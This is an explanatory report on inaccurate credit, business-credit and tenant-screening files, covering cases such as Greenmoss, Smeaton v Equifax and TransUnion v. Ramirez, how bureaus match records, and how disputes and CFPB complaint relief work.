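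The FTC said that D&B's sales staff continued to suggest that buying a product was likely to improve a firm's report, although D&B accepted only 28% of the trade references that firms submitted in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Between May 2022 and February 2024, D&B's own quality reviewers found serious errors in how staff described trade references in about 14% of the cases they examined, and in how staff described paid products in about 18%.

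The complaint also describes a failure that left data out of date on a large scale. On 14 March 2022, three weeks before the first order became final, D&B's systems began corrupting some of the payment data that feed its scores. The problem grew until, on 14 August, every update to one store of payment data failed. D&B told the FTC that it had moved the resources for checking these errors to other work and not replaced them, so the error messages went unnoticed. It found the fault on 7 September and fixed it four days later.

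During those six months, some customers saw inaccurate PAYDEX scores and ratings of how likely a supplier was to fail. The supplier rating is supposed to predict failure within the next three months, but for some firms the data behind it may have been more than three months old. The FTC doesn't say how many firms had wrong scores, only that 7,795 updates to manually submitted references failed. A firm could not easily have noticed the problem, because its score could be wrong if recent payments were missing, even when everything in its file was true.

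D&B agreed to pay about $5.7 million. The Justice Department's *Dun & Bradstreet to Pay $5.7M to Resolve Alleged Violations* (January 2026) lists a civil penalty of $2.06 million, $2.79 million in refunds and $0.92 million that D&B had already refunded. Under the new terms, an outside company must monitor sales calls, and D&B's leaders must certify each year that D&B is obeying the order. According to the FTC, D&B must also tell the agency within 60 days about certain failures to comply, including problems with updating its payment data.

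### A false bankruptcy and a false terrorism listing

Correcting the file does not undo decisions that customers have already made with it. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) describes an early example. In July 1976, D&B mistakenly told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont building contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student employed by D&B to review bankruptcy filings had mistaken a former Greenmoss employee's petition for the company's own.

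Greenmoss's president heard about the report the same day, while discussing future financing with the company's bank. D&B sent the five subscribers a correction about a week later but refused to tell Greenmoss who they were, so the company could not contact them itself. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensatory and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four. It held that the First Amendment did not require Greenmoss to prove that D&B knew the report was false or recklessly ignored the truth, because the report did not involve a matter of public concern.

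The 2022 order only partly solves the problem that Greenmoss had. If D&B deletes a payment record after a dispute, it must notify companies that received the record no earlier than 60 days before the dispute. But the disputing firm has to name those companies, and it may not know who bought its report.

In 2014, HSBC told the Finsbury Park Mosque in London that it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite" and that its account would be closed, according to the Brett Wilson Media Law Blog (2017). Many other banks then turned the mosque away. World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, had placed the mosque in the category "Terrorism". The mosque did not know this until a journalist, Peter Oborne, uncovered the entry in July 2015. Middle East Eye reported that 49 of the world's 50 biggest banks used World-Check at the time.

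The entry seems to have reflected the mosque's past. The mosque was once notorious for links to extremism but had operated entirely lawfully since 2005, according to Inforrm's *Finsbury Park Mosque v World-Check* (2017). After trying for months to have the entry removed, the mosque sued Thomson Reuters, then World-Check's owner, for libel. In February 2017, the company admitted in court that the category was wrong, apologised and agreed to pay £10,000 plus legal costs, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017).

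HSBC probably closed the mosque's account because of the entry. Inforrm's report of the court statement presents the closure as a result of the listing, but HSBC did not disclose its reason, and it closed the accounts of several other British Muslim organisations in the same year. The entry could also explain the later refusals, since any bank that consulted World-Check would have found it. After the settlement, the mosque's lawyers told IBTimes UK (2017) that 25 to 30 others had contacted them, believing that they were also in the database.

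## How do errors get into the files?

A student put a false bankruptcy in Greenmoss Builders' file by matching a court petition to the wrong debtor. Software now does most of this matching, and a loose rule can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Other errors are already in the data a bureau receives. A lender may send a wrong entry, a debt may change hands without its paperwork, a thief may borrow in someone else's name, or a court may reverse an order and the bureau's source may never report the reversal.

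### Errors that arrive with the data

Most entries in a credit file come from a lender's ledger. A clerk may credit a payment to the wrong account, or nobody may update the ledger after the facts change. For example, when an American court discharges a debt in bankruptcy, the borrower no longer has to pay it, but the account can still show as unpaid until the lender reports the change. BIIA's *Experian, Equifax, TransUnion Revised Consumer Class Deal OK'd* describes a class action over discharged debts that stayed on reports from all three bureaus, which agreed to pay $38.7 million after 14 years of litigation. Even without an update from the lender, a bureau can detect the conflict if the same file includes the bankruptcy. A bureau can also introduce errors into correct data, as Equifax did with its 2022 coding error.

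A lender that gives up on a debt may sell it, and the buyer may sell it again. If the latest buyer has only a name, an old address and a balance, it cannot tell whether the borrower settled with the first lender, and it may pursue a different person with the same name. A sale can also leave the same debt in the file twice. In the FTC's 2012 study, participants said that most of the collection entries they disputed were someone else's debts, as one would expect if collectors worked from poor records. But these entries include debts that agencies were collecting for the original lender, and some participants may not have recognised a debt buyer's name.

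Even careful matching doesn't catch identity theft. The thief applies with the victim's real name, birth date and Social Security number, so the account matches the victim's file, and the lender correctly reports that nobody is paying. Only evidence from outside the file can show that the victim never opened the account, and sometimes even strong evidence doesn't get the debt removed. NCLC's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* describes a Florida case in which the thief pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud, but the card lender and the bureau still refused to remove the debt from the victim's report. A court held neither of them responsible.

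Bureaus also mark some living people as dead. This can happen if a lender puts the death code on the wrong customer's account, or if one holder of a joint account dies and the code ends up in the survivor's file. According to NCLC, the mark can appear in a file whose card accounts show regular activity and payments. Software could easily flag that contradiction for a person to check before the bureau sold another report. Software alone could not always resolve the contradiction, since automatic payments may continue for a while after a real death.

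### Smeaton v Equifax

A bureau's copy of a public record becomes outdated when the bureau's source publishes an event but not its reversal. In the English case *Smeaton v Equifax*, the bureau copied its source correctly but still reported a man as bankrupt for four years after a court had cancelled the bankruptcy.

On 1 March 2001, a county court made a bankruptcy order against Keith Smeaton, who ran a small record company and had not paid his opponents' costs in an earlier lawsuit. Six days later, the order appeared in the London Gazette, the official journal for such notices, where Equifax got its bankruptcy data. On 12 March, a High Court judge suspended the order so that Smeaton could appeal. The county court rescinded it on 22 May 2002, with both sides' consent. Courts usually rescind an order because circumstances have changed, and can annul one that they should never have made. The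 law required a notice in the Gazette when someone became bankrupt, but not when a court rescinded the order, so the bankruptcy stayed in Smeaton's credit file until 17 July 2006.

The government also kept a register of bankruptcies and removed rescinded orders from it. But Judge Thornton (2012) explained in *Smeaton v Equifax Plc* that the bureaus could not get a full electronic copy of the register until 2008, and he saw no practical way for them to learn of removals before then. Courts rarely rescinded bankruptcy orders. They rescinded 24 in the year to March 2011, compared with 74,670 new orders made in 2009.

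Smeaton had never heard of credit bureaus until the bank NatWest refused his company an account and a loan in June 2006. He sued Equifax for £500,000. Judge Thornton ruled in his favour, but the Court of Appeal overturned the decision in February 2013. According to Pinsent Masons' *Credit reference agencies not obliged to ensure 'absolute' data accuracy*, the appeal judges held that data protection law required bureaus to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, but did not require perfect accuracy. They found that Equifax had met that standard because it used an authoritative source, copied it accurately and corrected the entry as soon as it learned of the mistake. They also held that bureaus owed people no separate duty of care in negligence.

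Panopticon's *Court of Appeal gives judgment on credit reference agencies* (2013) reports that Lord Justice Tomlinson wrote that a loan refusal based on wrong data usually causes only "temporary inconvenience", because the applicant can have the data corrected and ask the lender to reconsider. The dates in Smeaton's case partly support this view, since the false bankruptcy entry disappeared less than three weeks after NatWest's first refusal on 30 June. However, the bank refused again on 10 August, after the entry was gone. The entry may not have been decisive, since the file also showed an unpaid court judgment and eleven defaults, as Kelsall notes in *Russell Kelsall on the decision by the Court of Appeal*. The Court of Appeal firmly rejected Thornton's finding that the error had cost the company its loan. Still, a correction can only be quick if the person knows about the error, and Smeaton's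 had been in his file for years before a refusal revealed it.

### Why bureaus accept partial matches

A bureau must decide whose file each incoming record belongs to, and the identifiers in the record often differ from those in the file. People move, change their names when they marry, and apply for one card as William and another as Bill. Clerks mistype numbers, and court records often leave out Social Security numbers. If a bureau required every identifier to match, many records would not reach the right file, so the software accepts a record when enough identifiers match.

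According to NCLC, the bureaus accept a match on seven of a Social Security number's nine digits. A number still matches if someone swaps two neighbouring digits, a common typing error, because the other seven stay the same. But the rule can also match two different people's numbers. For any given number, 2,997 other possible numbers agree with it in at least seven places. If the numbers of 200 million people were spread evenly over the billion possible combinations, about 600 people would have a number that close to any one person's.

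Names and addresses are supposed to distinguish people with similar Social Security numbers, and they almost always do for someone with an unusual name. They work less well for a father and son who share a name and a house, or for twins called Maria and Marie. Relatives may also have similar numbers. Until 2011, the first three digits depended on where the application came from, so parents who applied for two children at once could receive numbers that differed only at the end. A mixed file is most likely when two people's names, addresses and numbers are all similar.

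The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) wants states to require credit bureaus to match all nine digits of a Social Security number. That would prevent some mixed files, which combine different people's records, but cause more missed matches, in which a record is left out of the file of the person it describes. A single mistyped digit could then keep a default out of a borrower's file, or a well-managed loan that would have earned them a better rate. The bureau might also open a second file for the same person and split their history between the two. Collecting better identifiers can reduce both kinds of mistake, but with the same data, a stricter rule generally reduces false matches and increases missed ones.

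### When most matches are false

False matches become a much bigger problem when software looks for something rare. Suppose a company screens 10 million people against a list that includes 100 of them. Its software finds all 100 and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, which is about 5,000 people. Of the roughly 5,100 people flagged, about 98% are not on the list.

The table compares this rule with two stricter ones. The number of people that each stricter rule misses is invented to show the trade-off.

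| False-match rate | False flags | True flags | People missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 100 | 0 | 98% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 80 | 20 | 86% |
| 0.0005% | 50 | 60 | 40 | 45% |

Even after a hundredfold cut in the false-match rate, nearly half of the flags are wrong. Comparing another identifier, such as birth date, works better. If adults' birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years, two unrelated people would share one about once in 22,000 comparisons. Checking birth dates would then leave, on average, fewer than one of the original 5,000 false flags. The result would be somewhat worse with real data, because people with the same name are often of similar age and some list entries may have a missing or wrong birth date.

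### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and it is generally unlawful for American businesses to deal with anyone on it. In 2002, TransUnion introduced an add-on to its credit reports that compared only the applicant's first and last names with those on the list, although the company also had birth dates and Social Security numbers in its files.

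The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) describes a 2005 lawsuit against TransUnion. Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, sued because the company had told a car dealership that she matched Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. On the verdict form, the jurors also urged TransUnion to overhaul its business practices. An appeals court called the failure to compare available birth dates "reprehensible". TransUnion then required an exact match on first and last names and described the result as a "potential" match, but it still did not compare birth dates.

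On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. After he agreed a price for a car, the dealer ran a credit check, and TransUnion's report included an alert that his name matched one on the OFAC list. A salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day, and the company sent a copy without the alert. It then told him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match, but not how to dispute it. He cancelled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

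Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter from TransUnion between 1 January and 26 July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully failed to disclose people's full files, send them a summary of their rights and use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. It awarded each member about $7,300, or more than $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

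The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the class could not sue for damages in federal court. During those seven months, TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports containing the alert for only 1,853 members, or 23% of the class. The majority said those people had suffered a harm much like defamation, so they could sue over the company's procedures. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no creditor had seen it. The majority compared this to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. A risk of future harm might justify an order to stop a practice, but it was not enough for damages. Only Ramirez could pursue the two claims about the mailings, because nobody had shown that the mailings harmed any other member.

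Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given each person a right to reasonable procedures, and that violating that right was enough for a lawsuit. Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. Her objection is strong, because nearly a quarter of the false alerts had reached creditors within seven months. The majority answered that the other plaintiffs had to prove harm and had not. The ruling limits only the federal courts, and Thomas noted that state courts might still hear such claims.

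After the case returned to the lower court, TransUnion settled for $9 million, including $4.2 million in legal fees (Clough, 2022, *TransUnion's $9M FCRA Deal Yields $4.2M Atty Fees*). The case shows how poorly name-only matching can work, but it cannot give an exact error rate because the class consisted of people with false alerts. In his dissent, Thomas cited the appeals court's observation that TransUnion could not confirm that any alert it sold was accurate.

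### Loose matching in tenant screening

Companies that screen tenants for landlords often have to match applicants to court records without a Social Security number. The FTC alleged that from at least January 2012 to September 2017, one of these companies, RealPage, required an exact match only on the last name. Its software accepted approximate matches on first name, middle name and date of birth. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Reaches $3 Million Settlement with a Tenant Screening Company* gives the example of an applicant named Anthony Jones, born on 15 October 1967. The software would match him to the criminal records of Antony, Antonio or Antoinette Jones with the same birth date.

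A search for Anthony can reasonably include Antony, since a court clerk may have dropped a letter, as long as someone then compares the other details. The FTC mainly objected that RealPage applied only limited filters to the results and had no procedures for assessing how accurate they were. RealPage sent landlords reports that falsely showed some applicants as having criminal records.

Screening companies can also get bad matches from their suppliers. The FTC alleged that AppFolio, another tenant-screening company, relied on a vendor's procedures without knowing much about them, even though the vendor expressly disclaimed the accuracy of its data, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC settles claims alleging tenant background screening company failed to use reasonable* (2020). The FTC said some of AppFolio's reports contained records of people with a different name or birth date,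 and others included eviction records more than seven years old, which the law generally bars from such reports.

In a case from July 2026, the FTC alleged that a tenant-screening company did not tell applicants about one of its sources, a database that supplied additional names and past addresses (Orrick, 2026). Compliance Alliance identifies the company as RentGrow and the database as LexisNexis Accurint. RentGrow used the old addresses and middle names to match applicants to criminal and eviction records. If the database listed an address where an applicant had never lived, RentGrow could attach a stranger's eviction to them. The applicant might then see the false eviction in the report without seeing the false address that caused the match.

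### How the bureaus say they control accuracy

In the Smeaton case, Equifax said that since 2008 it has received a complete copy of the English insolvency register every working day. Software compares each copy with the previous one and immediately amends the credit files affected by any addition or removal. According to Thornton, Equifax's lawyer said the risk of wrongly reporting someone as bankrupt was now "almost zero".

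That is the company's own estimate, made while defending a lawsuit, but the method should solve Smeaton's problem. Equifax will detect when the government deletes a rescinded order, even if nobody publishes a notice. The method depends on a single, complete register whose keeper reliably removes cancelled entries. It also doesn't stop Equifax from attaching a new bankruptcy to the wrong person with the same name.

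The American bureaus' screening of lenders' files does little to catch a plausible record about the wrong person. TransUnion addressed matching directly after the Cortez verdict. It began requiring an exact name match, which would have cleared Cortez, whose surname differs by a letter from the one on the list, but did not help Ramirez. It also began calling the result a "potential" match, which was more accurate but left the dealer to work out whether Ramirez was the man on the list, and the dealer refused to sell to him.

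### Who pays for a wrong match

A lender that misses an applicant's past default may lose the whole loan, and a business that misses a name on the OFAC list may break the law. After a false match, the business loses at most a customer. The Nissan dealer still made the sale, because Ramirez's wife bought the car.

Suppose a missed default costs a lender $5,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it $200 in lost profit. The lender would then accept up to 25 false matches to avoid one missed default, without counting what the rejected borrowers lose. These amounts are invented, but they show how a matching rule can make sense for the lender and still produce mostly wrong matches.

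The bureau has reason to prefer the same rule because the lender is its customer. TransUnion charged businesses extra for reports with OFAC alerts. Some buyers may have wanted the alerts mainly to prove that they had screened their customers, and a false alert serves that purpose as well as a true one.

Lawsuits and fines make false matches more expensive for the companies that sell the reports. But RealPage paid only $3 million in a case that covered more than five years of reports. Since the *Ramirez* ruling, people usually find it hard to win damages in federal court if their false matches have not reached anyone outside the bureau. A bureau therefore risks less from a false match it has not yet sold, even though correcting it at that stage could prevent the most harm.

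## What happens when someone disputes an error?

A person who finds a mistake in their credit report can dispute it with the bureau for free, and the bureau must then check it, a process known in US law as a reinvestigation. For most disputes about debts, the bureau sends the furnisher a short coded message and follows the furnisher's coded reply. This is quick and can fix a simple slip if the furnisher's ledger is right, but it works badly when the ledger is wrong, because the furnisher is judging its own mistake.

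The CFPB described the dispute procedure in detail in its January 2025 order against Equifax, which covers failures going back to at least October 2017. Equifax was processing about 765,000 disputes a month. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has ruled on them.

### From a letter to a two-digit code

Suppose a borrower has repaid a car loan, but her Equifax report still shows that she owes $3,000. She writes to Equifax and encloses a letter from the lender confirming that she has paid.

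An Equifax agent chooses one or two numeric codes to describe a consumer's problem. The CFPB found that the company's procedures encouraged agents to use only a few common, generic codes. Consumers who used the website picked from ready-made descriptions that corresponded to less than a quarter of the codes. From a generic code, a lender might learn that a consumer disputes the balance, but not that the lender credited her last payment to another customer. The form also has a field for extra text, but agents had little instruction on what to write there, and some of what Equifax sent was cryptic or garbled. People who disputed online rarely wrote anything, because the website didn't explain what would help.

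Equifax must notify the lender within five business days. It does so through e-OSCAR, an industry-wide electronic system that it owns jointly with three other bureaus. The message contains the codes, any extra text and copies of the borrower's documents. According to the FTC, the bureaus began sending lenders these documents after the 2012 accuracy study, through a new version of e-OSCAR, and at first only for disputes that arrived by post.

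The lender replies with a two-digit code indicating whether the entry is accurate, needs changing or should be deleted. If something needs changing, the lender also supplies the new figures. The lender has no way to explain what it checked or why it reached that answer. Equifax then keeps, changes or deletes the entry accordingly, in a process the CFPB called almost entirely automated.

Equifax has 30 days from receiving the dispute to finish investigating it, or 45 if the borrower sends more relevant information during those 30 days. It must send her the result within five business days of finishing.

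Equifax handles some disputes differently. It sends those about bankruptcies to a company that supplies it with court records, and it settles a small number itself, for example when someone sends a document that counts as proof under its internal rules.

### Unread documents and contradictory letters

The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without any review in the vast majority of disputes. It did this even when the person's own documents contradicted the answer. Deferring to the furnisher can be reasonable, because the furnisher has the account records and the bureau has only a summary of them. Equifax's software rejected some illogical answers but let others through. The company also had no process for considering whether a particular furnisher had a wider problem with its data.

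Equifax's rules for accepting documents made it harder for people to prove their case. A document generally had to show the person's name, address and full account number, and sometimes the furnisher's letterhead. Companies often print only the last few digits of an account number for security, so Equifax could reject a genuine letter. Equifax did not publish the rules or tell people why it had rejected a document. Its agents did not look at most documents submitted in online disputes, which broke its own policy.

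The handling of bankruptcy disputes had a similar weakness. Before February 2023, Equifax generally did not pass the documents people sent to its court-records supplier, which ran an automated search and sent back a brief answer. Equifax's procedures also did not call for agents to look up the case in PACER, the federal courts' cheap online record system, even when someone had sent papers that contradicted the supplier.

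Equifax's letters about dispute results could be hard to interpret. In some, Equifax told people both that it had verified the information as accurate and that it had deleted the item. None showed the entry before and after the dispute, so a person would have to compare two reports to find the change. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 people that it was still investigating when it had already finished.

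Mistakes in handling disputes could also help people who had defaulted. When Equifax missed the deadline, it sometimes deleted the disputed entry even if the furnisher had confirmed it, so a real default could disappear from a person's record.

Someone whose dispute fails can dispute the same item again, but Equifax presumed a dispute to be frivolous if the person had already filed two about that item within 90 days and offered nothing new. Such a rule can discourage people from flooding the bureau with the same claim. However, Equifax had no good way to distinguish those people from someone whose first dispute it had mishandled, or whose corrected entry had changed back.

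### How deleted entries come back

Putting deleted information back in a person's file is called reinsertion. A bureau may do this only if the furnisher certifies that the information is complete and accurate, and the bureau must then tell the person within five business days.

Equifax usually kept a hidden trace of a deleted entry so that its software could block the same entry if a furnisher sent it again. Sometimes it erased the entry completely, which left nothing to compare a new record with. Even with a trace, the software blocked a new record only if certain fields matched exactly or almost exactly. So if a hospital sold an unpaid bill to a debt buyer, the buyer's record would carry a different company name, and the debt could return to the file as if it were new.

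Equifax required a near-perfect match before it recognised a debt that it had already deleted. Bureaus are less strict when they decide whose file a record belongs to. According to NCLC, they accept a Social Security number with two wrong digits. Both practices let more records into the files, including more wrong ones.

Equifax had no code for complaints that a deleted debt had returned. It typically treated such a complaint as a new dispute and did not check whether it had removed the debt before. The furnisher would then receive a routine question about an apparently ordinary debt.

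In March 2022, a coding error caused Equifax's systems to duplicate entries for some of the debts in collection that people had disputed, leaving extra copies in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the copies until at least November. While removing them, it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had created since the start of 2020.

The CFPB did not say how often deleted entries return. The only direct measurement comes from the FTC's follow-up to its 2012 study, for which researchers obtained new reports for 202 people who had won a change about a year earlier. A deleted entry had come back for two of them, or 1%. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, got 13% in a 2005 survey of people who remembered having something removed. The FTC's figure is better because it comes from comparing reports rather than from memory,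 but with only 202 people, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 3.5%.

One of the two people persuaded a bureau to delete a $487 collection, which would have raised his score from 576 to 607. The collection returned with a balance of $817, and the gain disappeared. The other person disputed a phone company account that she said wasn't hers. Two bureaus deleted it, but it came back at one of them as a debt in collection. Her case fits the weakness that the CFPB later described at Equifax, where the block could miss a debt that returned in a different form. Neither person recalled any notice from the bureau.

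The two entries that returned were on two of 393 corrected reports, or about 0.5%, but even a rate that low can affect many people. If half of the disputes Equifax receives each month led to a change, and 0.5% of those changes were later reversed, about 1,900 corrections a month would fail.

### A $240,000 student loan

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, could not get a $240,000 student loan removed from her credit reports, although she had documents showing that the debt was her ex-husband's. ProPublica (2026) reported that the loan had cut her credit score by about 85 points and threatened her plan to move with her disabled father to a more accessible home.

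She disputed the loan with the bureaus twice, then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers, and none addressed her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying that it did not believe the dispute had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

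TransUnion did not respond to ProPublica about Sheppard's case, but said that it cannot change a furnisher's information without sufficient documentation and clear instructions from the consumer. It is hard to see what clearer documentation she could have sent. The loan company's database probably still listed her as a borrower, in which case an automated check against it would confirm the debt every time, whatever the account manager had written.

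The procedure can also fail when a good record is missing. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had refused to restore a mortgage that had wrongly disappeared from his file. Lenders then turned him down for having too short a credit history, although he had been paying the mortgage for a decade. His mortgage company, Wells Fargo, apologised and promised to investigate only after a reporter contacted it.

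People like Sheppard get so little attention partly because the bureaus have few people to handle disputes. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes about 38 million items, or about 222,000 items each. If each had worked 250 eight-hour days without help from software, they would have had about 32 seconds per item. TransUnion says it has since hired more people but would not say how many.

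The other two bureaus had larger teams, according to figures from a congressional inquiry reproduced in the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023). Between 2019 and 2021, Equifax's team fell from 1,300 to 1,040, which the company attributed to automation, while Experian's grew from 550 to 730. TransUnion's fell by a third. More automation doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, since software can correct a mistyped balance as well as a person can, but someone has to read the consumer's letter when it contains the evidence.

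### How often disputes work

Most people who dispute something get at least part of what they want. In the FTC's 2012 study, whose participants had a trained helper, 79% of those who filed a dispute got at least one change, but only 37% got a change on every item they disputed.

In 2015, the FTC reported that researchers had interviewed 121 participants about their unresolved disputes. Of these, 84 still believed that at least one entry was wrong, and half of those 84 had given up. The most common reason, given for 40% of the abandoned disputes, was that the error was unimportant or that they weren't interested in pursuing it. They cited lack of time for 23% and little hope of success for 10%.

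Many could not say how the bureau had reached its decision. Of the 121, 49 said no bureau had told them the result, though some of them may have forgotten the notice or thrown it away as junk mail. About half of those who remembered a notice said it contained no explanation.

These interviews cannot show how many of the 84 were right, because nobody checked the furnishers' records and people do misremember. The researchers reached 51 of the 78 participants who had claimed that an account was not theirs, and 14 of those 51 (27%) now thought that it was or might be. The FTC reported this as 18% because it divided by all 78.

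### Why the relief rate fell and rose

People can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and publishes how the company closed it. The company has up to 60 days to give a final answer. If it reports a correction or another remedy, the CFPB counts the complaint as closed with relief. The relief rate is the share of complaints closed this way. For the bureaus, relief nearly always means a change to a credit report.

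The three bureaus' combined relief rate fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to under 2% in 2021. During those years, they started to answer most complaints with standard replies. Experian and TransUnion told many people that a third party seemed to have written their complaint, and took no further action. Equifax and TransUnion told others that they had passed the complaint to their own dispute departments, but did not tell the CFPB the outcome. Some of those people may have had errors corrected without being counted in the relief rate, so the rate probably fell further than the number of corrections did.

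In January 2022, the CFPB published a report criticising these practices. The bureaus then began to write more individual answers, and relief rose sharply. By late 2022, TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half.

Equifax was still reporting almost none, although many of its letters told people that it had changed or deleted something. To investigate, the CFPB took July 2022 complaints that people had sent to all three bureaus on the same day, with the same description and attachments. It searched the bureaus' written replies for words such as "update" and "remove".

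| Bureau | Complaints | Closed as relief | Reply suggests a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 8,693 | 53 (0.6%) | 4,415 (51%) |
| Experian | 8,454 | 2,441 (29%) | 2,327 (28%) |
| TransUnion | 8,685 | 3,876 (45%) | 3,614 (42%) |

Equifax almost never fixed anything according to its own labels, but according to the wording of its letters, it did so more often than the other two bureaus. The word search is crude because it also counted replies saying that an item was not on file, but that can hardly explain the gap between 53 and 4,415. The official relief rate can therefore be badly wrong for an individual company.

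### Falling relief and rising corrections

In March 2026, ProPublica reported that Experian had given relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate started to drop in the summer of 2025, and by October it was giving relief about half as often as before. Equifax's rate showed no similar decline.

ProPublica connected the drops to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, which stopped nearly all of its work in February 2025. The timing fits, and so does the exception, Equifax, which had just agreed to pay $15 million and overhaul its dispute process under a binding order. But the comparison covers only three companies, in a year when the number of complaints was also growing fast. TransUnion gave another reason for its lower rate, saying it had begun to move third-party complaints without enough documentation to an internal channel, whose results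 would not appear in the CFPB's figures. Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about the decline.

In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB gave a much more favourable picture, saying the three bureaus had closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Both accounts can be true, because ProPublica calculated a percentage for each company and the CFPB gave a total for all three. The figures in this table are invented, except for Experian's percentages, which roughly follow ProPublica's.

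| Bureau | Complaints, year 1 | Relief, year 1 | Complaints, year 2 | Relief, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 1,000,000 | 600,000 (60%) | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 (60%) |
| TransUnion | 1,000,000 | 500,000 (50%) | 2,000,000 | 900,000 (45%) |
| Experian | 1,000,000 | 200,000 (20%) | 2,000,000 | 20,000 (1%) |
| All three | 3,000,000 | 1,300,000 (43%) | 6,000,000 | 2,120,000 (35%) |

In this example, total relief rises by more than 60% even though Experian has almost stopped giving any, so the increase doesn't help people whose errors are at Experian.

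The CFPB also said that companies had been using different definitions of "closed with non-monetary relief", without naming them. The Equifax figures from 2022 show how much the definition can matter. Experian may have made far fewer corrections in 2025, or it may have recorded them under another heading. Searching its written replies, as the CFPB did in 2022, would help to show which.

The relief rate covers only a small share of disputes. Clyburn (2022), who chaired a House subcommittee that obtained data from the bureaus, wrote that in each year from 2019 to 2021 people filed at least 22 times as many disputes directly with the bureaus as complaints through the CFPB. The outcomes of those direct disputes are not public, according to ProPublica, so nobody outside the bureaus and their regulators can tell how many lead to a correction.

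### Credit-repair firms and AI-written complaints

The bureaus argue that low relief rates mostly reflect bad complaints. Credit-repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries, and some promise to remove debts that are real. In a study the bureaus commissioned, analysts found that nearly half of the complaints about the bureaus seemed to share wording, which the analysts took as a sign that credit-repair firms were behind those complaints. Experian told regulators in July 2025 that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate.

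The growth in complaints gives this argument some weight. The CFPB received just over 150,000 complaints about credit and consumer reports in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. Reports are unlikely to have become more than 30 times less accurate in six years. A credit-repair firm also has a reason to dispute true debts in bulk, because a bureau must delete an entry that the furnisher doesn't confirm in time. If the firm sends enough disputes, some will succeed by default, and lenders will see a better record than the person has earned.

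But the bureaus' methods for spotting these complaints also flagged complaints from many honest people. According to the CFPB, in 2021 the bureaus were rejecting complaints that used sample letters published by the CFPB and the FTC. Of the complaints that came from identifiably unique sources, Experian had also attributed nearly half to third parties. And third parties are allowed to complain on someone's behalf if they have permission and say who they are.

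The CFPB tested the screening by comparing complaints that had passed it with complaints that the bureaus answered after relaxing it. Bureau employees who handled complaints in both periods gave relief in 14% of the first group and more than 56% of the second. This counts against the bureaus' claim, because the complaints that passed should have had the higher relief rate if the screens had mainly removed bogus ones. It does not show that 56% of complaints had merit, however. The CFPB had publicly criticised the bureaus in the meantime, so they may have become more willing to grant any request, including one to delete a true debt.

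Artificial intelligence has made the argument harder to settle. In June 2026, the CFPB listed AI tools that can act for a person, credit-repair firms and social-media influencers among the causes of the surge, but gave no count for any of them. According to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*, a report by the legal-analytics company Lex Machina found that federal consumer-protection lawsuits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit-reporting cases, and that AI tools were prompting more grievances.

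A complaint written by AI may be true or false. A credit-repair firm can use a chatbot to reword the same weak claim many times, which would defeat a filter that looks for repeated phrases. A chatbot can also help someone who writes poorly explain a real error and list the evidence. Bureaus and furnishers have automated their side of disputes for years, and the CFPB warned in 2023 that consumers would do the same. Better letters would help more if someone at the bureau or the furnisher read them, but they may achieve little if the bureau still reduces each one to a generic code before it reaches the furnisher.

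### Changes to the complaint portal in 2026

The bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association, wanted the CFPB to send more people to the bureaus first and to keep the remaining complaints private. Early in 2026, a week after receiving a letter from the association, the agency added three notices that people must click through before filing a public complaint. According to ProPublica, the notices warn that a company may ignore the complaint if the person has not already disputed the error with the bureau. The association said the changes were needed because of widespread misuse, and pointed out that the complaint portal had briefly carried a similar notice around 2012.

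In the year to September 2022, more than 93% of those who complained about the three bureaus said they had first tried to fix the problem with the company. The bureaus' own records of earlier disputes were much less consistent. Equifax reported that a falling share of complainants had disputed before, while Experian and TransUnion reported a rising share. The CFPB thought inaccurate answers from the bureaus were the more likely explanation. If a bureau fails to find a person's earlier dispute, it could wrongly treat the complaint as premature.

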